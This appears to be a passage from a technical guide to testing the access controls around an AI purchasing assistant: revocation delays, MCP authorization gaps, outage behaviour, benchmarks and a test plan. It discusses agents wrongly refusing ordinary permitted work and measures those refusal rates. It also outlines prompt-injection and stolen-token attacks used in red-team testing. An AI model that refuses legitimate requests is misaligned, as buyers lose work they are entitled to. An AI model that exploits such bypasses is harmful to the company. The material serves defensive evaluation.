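A server may also remember one caller's authorization and apply it to another. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes detecting missing checks by sending all calls to an MCP server through a proxy and recording which ones succeed without an authorization prompt or an error. The tester can have the buyer authorize the assistant, then have a second agent with no authorization of its own try to place an order through the same server. The server fails if the order goes through.

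For the outage test, the tester stops the service that holds the company's rules while the script sends one permitted and one forbidden order every minute. The tester then restores the service and tries a broken network connection, a 30-second delay in each answer, and an empty set of rules. The tool fails if a forbidden order goes through during any of these faults. In Zhu and Wang's design, missing or ambiguous evidence never counts as permission.

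The company decides beforehand which orders the assistant may place during an outage. It might stop all orders but let the assistant keep reading price lists. When the service returns, the tester checks that the tool applies the current rules and that no delayed order goes through twice.

### Ordinary work and wrongful refusals

A tool that refuses everything would pass all the tests so far except those that make permitted calls. To measure how the governance tool affects everyday work, the tester takes 200 ordinary requests from the past few months and has the live assistant carry out each one twice, once with the tool and once without it.

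Suppose the agent completes 184 of 200 requests without the tool and 171 with it. Models make different mistakes from one run to the next, so the difference of 13 doesn't measure wrongful refusals. To count those, someone has to read the refusals and decide which calls the company's rules should have allowed. If wrongful refusals caused nine requests to fail, the rate is 4.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 2% to 8%. At 40 purchases a week, the buyer would face about two wrongful refusals a week.

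The judgment has to allow for different ways of doing the same job. Liu gave the agent in the experiment only the write permissions that a reference solution used. On tasks without attacks, agents succeeded in 68 of 69 scored sessions when nothing checked their calls, but in 60 of 68 with one checking program and 59 of 67 with the other. Liu later examined 241 refused writes from two studies and found 219 that differed from the reference in substance, not just in format. But a different meeting time or title may still be acceptable to the user, so these refusals weren't necessarily correct.

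Over-strict rules can also come from a mistaken idea of who may do what. A simpler setup in the same study refused a legitimate read because the caller didn't own the document, although the owner had delegated access. The purchasing test should include similar requests, such as one from a colleague covering for the buyer.

SC Media adds a test of credential rotation, in which the tester replaces the assistant's credential halfway through a long task. The assistant should finish the task without anyone restarting it.

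### Measuring the delay after revocation

Suppose a vendor promises "immediate" revocation. Before the test, the company decides to accept a delay of up to 60 seconds. The script reads supplier 417's record once a second with the assistant's token. An administrator revokes the token, and the script keeps calling for another 70 minutes, which is longer than the token's 60-minute lifetime. The tester repeats this 50 times, with a new token each time, and records the last successful call in each run.

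| Last successful call after revocation | Runs |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 seconds | 34 |
| 6 to 60 seconds | 13 |
| 1,210 seconds | 1 |
| 2,875 seconds | 1 |
| 3,540 seconds | 1 |

A vendor could truthfully quote the median delay of 4 seconds, but the maximum is 3,540 seconds (59 minutes), so the claim of immediate revocation is false. Three of the 50 runs, or 6%, exceeded the company's own limit, with a 95% interval of 2% to 16%. The tester finds that these three runs reached an older server that checks only a token's signature, so each token worked until it expired. If the tester had stopped calling after ten minutes, they could have reported only that the longest delay was at least ten minutes.

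Even 50 runs can miss a rare fault. If one revocation in 100 took an hour, 50 runs would miss it about 60% of the time. The runs take 58 hours one after another, or six hours in parallel on ten test accounts.

Leon ran a similar test for the security company Aikido, described in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a Google API key and then sent three to five requests a second until no valid response had come back for several minutes. The last successful request came nearly 8 minutes after deletion in the fastest trial and nearly 23 minutes after in the slowest, with a median of about 16. Google told users in its deletion dialog that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests", according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*.

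During the delay, some requests succeeded while others failed. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, so a tester who stopped at the first refusal could have reported a delay of a few seconds. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from a machine in the eastern US succeeded, compared with 32% from one in southeast Asia. Google's service account keys stopped working after about 5 seconds, so each of the assistant's credentials needs its own test, even if one provider issues them all.

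The tester also has to check whether the gateways to an agent's tools refuse calls after revocation, because a receiver can confirm a revocation message that never reaches them. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Both receivers confirmed and stored the message, but the researchers had blocked one of them from passing it on. Of the 225 calls in the test, 112 went to that receiver's gateways, which accepted them all, and the calls changed real files and database records. The researchers chose how to divide the calls, so 112 out of 225 isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails. In a further experiment with a live agent, the same fault let through 344 calls, which caused 145 changes. When the message reached every gateway, the gateways refused all 31 later calls.

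The tester should repeat the 50 runs with small test orders and count the orders that appear in the purchasing system, because a confirmation on the tool's dashboard doesn't count as a result. Further variations of the test cover cases that a test with a single access token misses.

| Variation | Setup | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | Revoke the mailbox grant, then ask for a new access token every minute for a day | The sign-in service issues one |
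| The user's own access | Remove the buyer's right to place orders while the assistant is working for the buyer | The assistant places an order after the 60 seconds |
| Sub-agent | End the assistant's delegation to the furniture agent | The furniture agent can still spend the buyer's budget, or can no longer work for the facilities manager |
| Queued job | Submit 30 orders for overnight processing and revoke access a minute later | The purchasing system places any of them |

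Revocation can take longer to reach sub-agents than the agent that hired them. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers five-minute tokens, with revocation taking effect at the next refresh, and notes that the delay then depends on the depth of the delegation tree. Suppose the buyer withdraws permission just after the assistant's token is renewed. Just before that token expires, the furniture agent uses it to get its own five-minute token, and a subcontractor's agent does the same just before the furniture agent's token expires. The subcontractor's token could still work almost 15 minutes after the buyer withdrew permission, unless each new token must expire no later than its parent. The test should measure the delay at every level.

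*VERA* (2026) calculates how many actions such delays allow. If an agent can make v calls a minute, a token lasts T minutes and notice of revocation takes d minutes to arrive, the company should plan for up to v × (T + d) calls. At two orders a minute, with a 60-minute token and a one-minute delay, that is 122 orders. If each order could be worth $5,000 and there were no total budget, a thief could spend $610,000 after the company had revoked the token.

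### Benchmarks and test frameworks

Published benchmarks cover parts of this work, mostly the tests that need a live model.

| Benchmark or framework | What it measures | What a company still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Fixed attacks on a live model, and completed user tasks | Attackers who adapt, and credentials |
| AutoDojo | Attacks rewritten for each defense, and completed user tasks | Credentials, other routes, revocation |
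| AgentDyn | Fixed attacks during long tasks that require changes of plan | Attackers who adapt, and credentials |
| Liu's MCP benchmark | Scripted violations, ordinary workflows and audit records | The company's own tool and services |
| RAMPART | Whatever scenarios the developers write | Anything they didn't think of |

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to new information. A defense can therefore score well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan and making it ignore every instruction it reads along the way. AgentDyn's 60 tasks all require the agent to change its plan and contain helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a request to log in before paying. Its shopping tasks take 9.3 steps on average and offer 39 tools, which makes them the closest published match for the purchasing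 assistant.

Many defenses did badly on these tasks. Agents completed almost none of them when protected by PIGuard or a similar filter, ProtectAI. Progent lost much of its usefulness because it is hard to write accurate rules for so many tools, whereas it lowered scores by at most seven percentage points on the simpler tasks in the AutoDojo study. A vendor that measures wrongful refusals on simple tasks may therefore greatly underestimate how often they will occur in a company's real work.

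Liu's benchmark comes closest to a test of permissions. It has 18 scripted violations and 25 legitimate workflows. A setup with no authorization allowed all 18 violations, while the two checking programs blocked them all and let every workflow finish. Liu wrote both programs and built the cases around the rules they enforce, so the perfect scores confirm that the checks work as specified but don't show how secure other MCP servers are.

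Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART as a framework for writing safety tests that run whenever developers change an agent. Each test connects to the agent, gives it a scenario and checks which tools it called and what changed. Because a model can behave differently from run to run, developers can repeat a test many times and require, for example, safe behavior in at least 80% of runs. That threshold may be acceptable when a failure means a clumsy reply, but it is too low when the agent could send money to a thief. If each hostile email had an independent 20% chance of success, an attacker who sent ten would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

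RAMPART's most mature tests cover hostile text in emails and documents. RAMPART builds on PyRIT, an older Microsoft tool that tests behavior passing through a model. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT has no built-in way to validate enforcement by the system around the model. RAMPART also checks tool calls and their effects, but a company would still need scripts to try the operations its model never attempts.

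Buyers don't yet have a common score for comparing different kinds of protection. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation systems and permission systems against one another on a shared benchmark. The enforcement methods in the review also assume an honest policy author and don't address mistakes in the policy. If somebody enters a spending limit as $50,000 instead of $5,000, a tool can enforce it perfectly and still permit a $40,000 order.

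### A test plan for the purchasing assistant

The company runs the plan in the test environment, after the supplier directory's operator has given written permission to send requests to its service. Before the first run, the tester records the versions of the model, the assistant's instructions, the governance tool and each service. Someone other than the vendor chooses the test cases and keeps the results.

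| Test | Caller and trials | The tool fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Script; 60 permitted and 60 forbidden calls, all different | Any forbidden change appears in the purchasing system |
| Hostile text, fixed | Live model; 60 emails, five runs each | Bank details change, or an order goes to an unapproved supplier |
| Hostile text, adapting | Live model; 20 attack goals, 15 rewrites each | The same changes occur even once |
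| Stolen token | Script on a second machine; ten tokens | Any request without the signing key succeeds |
| Direct requests | Script; every credential on every known route | Any service accepts what the tool would refuse |
| Outage | Script; four kinds of fault, 30 minutes each | Any forbidden order goes through |
| Ordinary work | Live model; 200 requests, with and without the tool | The upper end of the interval for wrongful refusals is above 10% |
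| Revocation | Script; 50 runs for each credential, 70 minutes each | Any call succeeds after 60 seconds |
| Refresh tokens, sub-agents and queued jobs | Script; ten runs of each variation | Access continues or returns after the agreed time |

Seventy minutes is long enough to test a token that expires after 60. For the directory's API key, which never expires, the script should continue until an hour has passed without a success. The tester reports each row separately, with the number of inconclusive runs, because a good average could hide a complete failure in one row. A failure doesn't necessarily rule out the tool. For example, if the directory accepts direct requests with a copied key, the company may be able to restrict the key to requests from the gateway's address and run that row again.

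### When to test again

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that an agent's access can grow without any change to the agent's code, for instance when someone connects another tool or a tool server changes its descriptions. It recommends requiring new approval or narrowing permissions after such changes and when an agent delegates to a sub-agent. The company can run its access tests at the same times.

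| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a changed description or argument | Permission limits, direct requests, hostile text, ordinary work |
| A new model or new instructions | Hostile text, ordinary work |
| A changed limit, role or list of suppliers | Permission limits, ordinary work |
| A new sub-agent or a new kind of delegation | Permission limits, revocation, sub-agents |
| A new credential or a different way of storing one | Stolen token, direct requests, revocation |
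| A new version of the governance tool or sign-in service | All |

After an incident, the tester writes a test that recreates it, confirms that the test fails on the old setup, and adds the test to the plan. The scripted tests that need fewer resources should also run every week, even if the company has changed nothing, because the supplier directory's operator could add a new action behind an existing API call without changing the call's name or arguments. The company might have no other way to find out.
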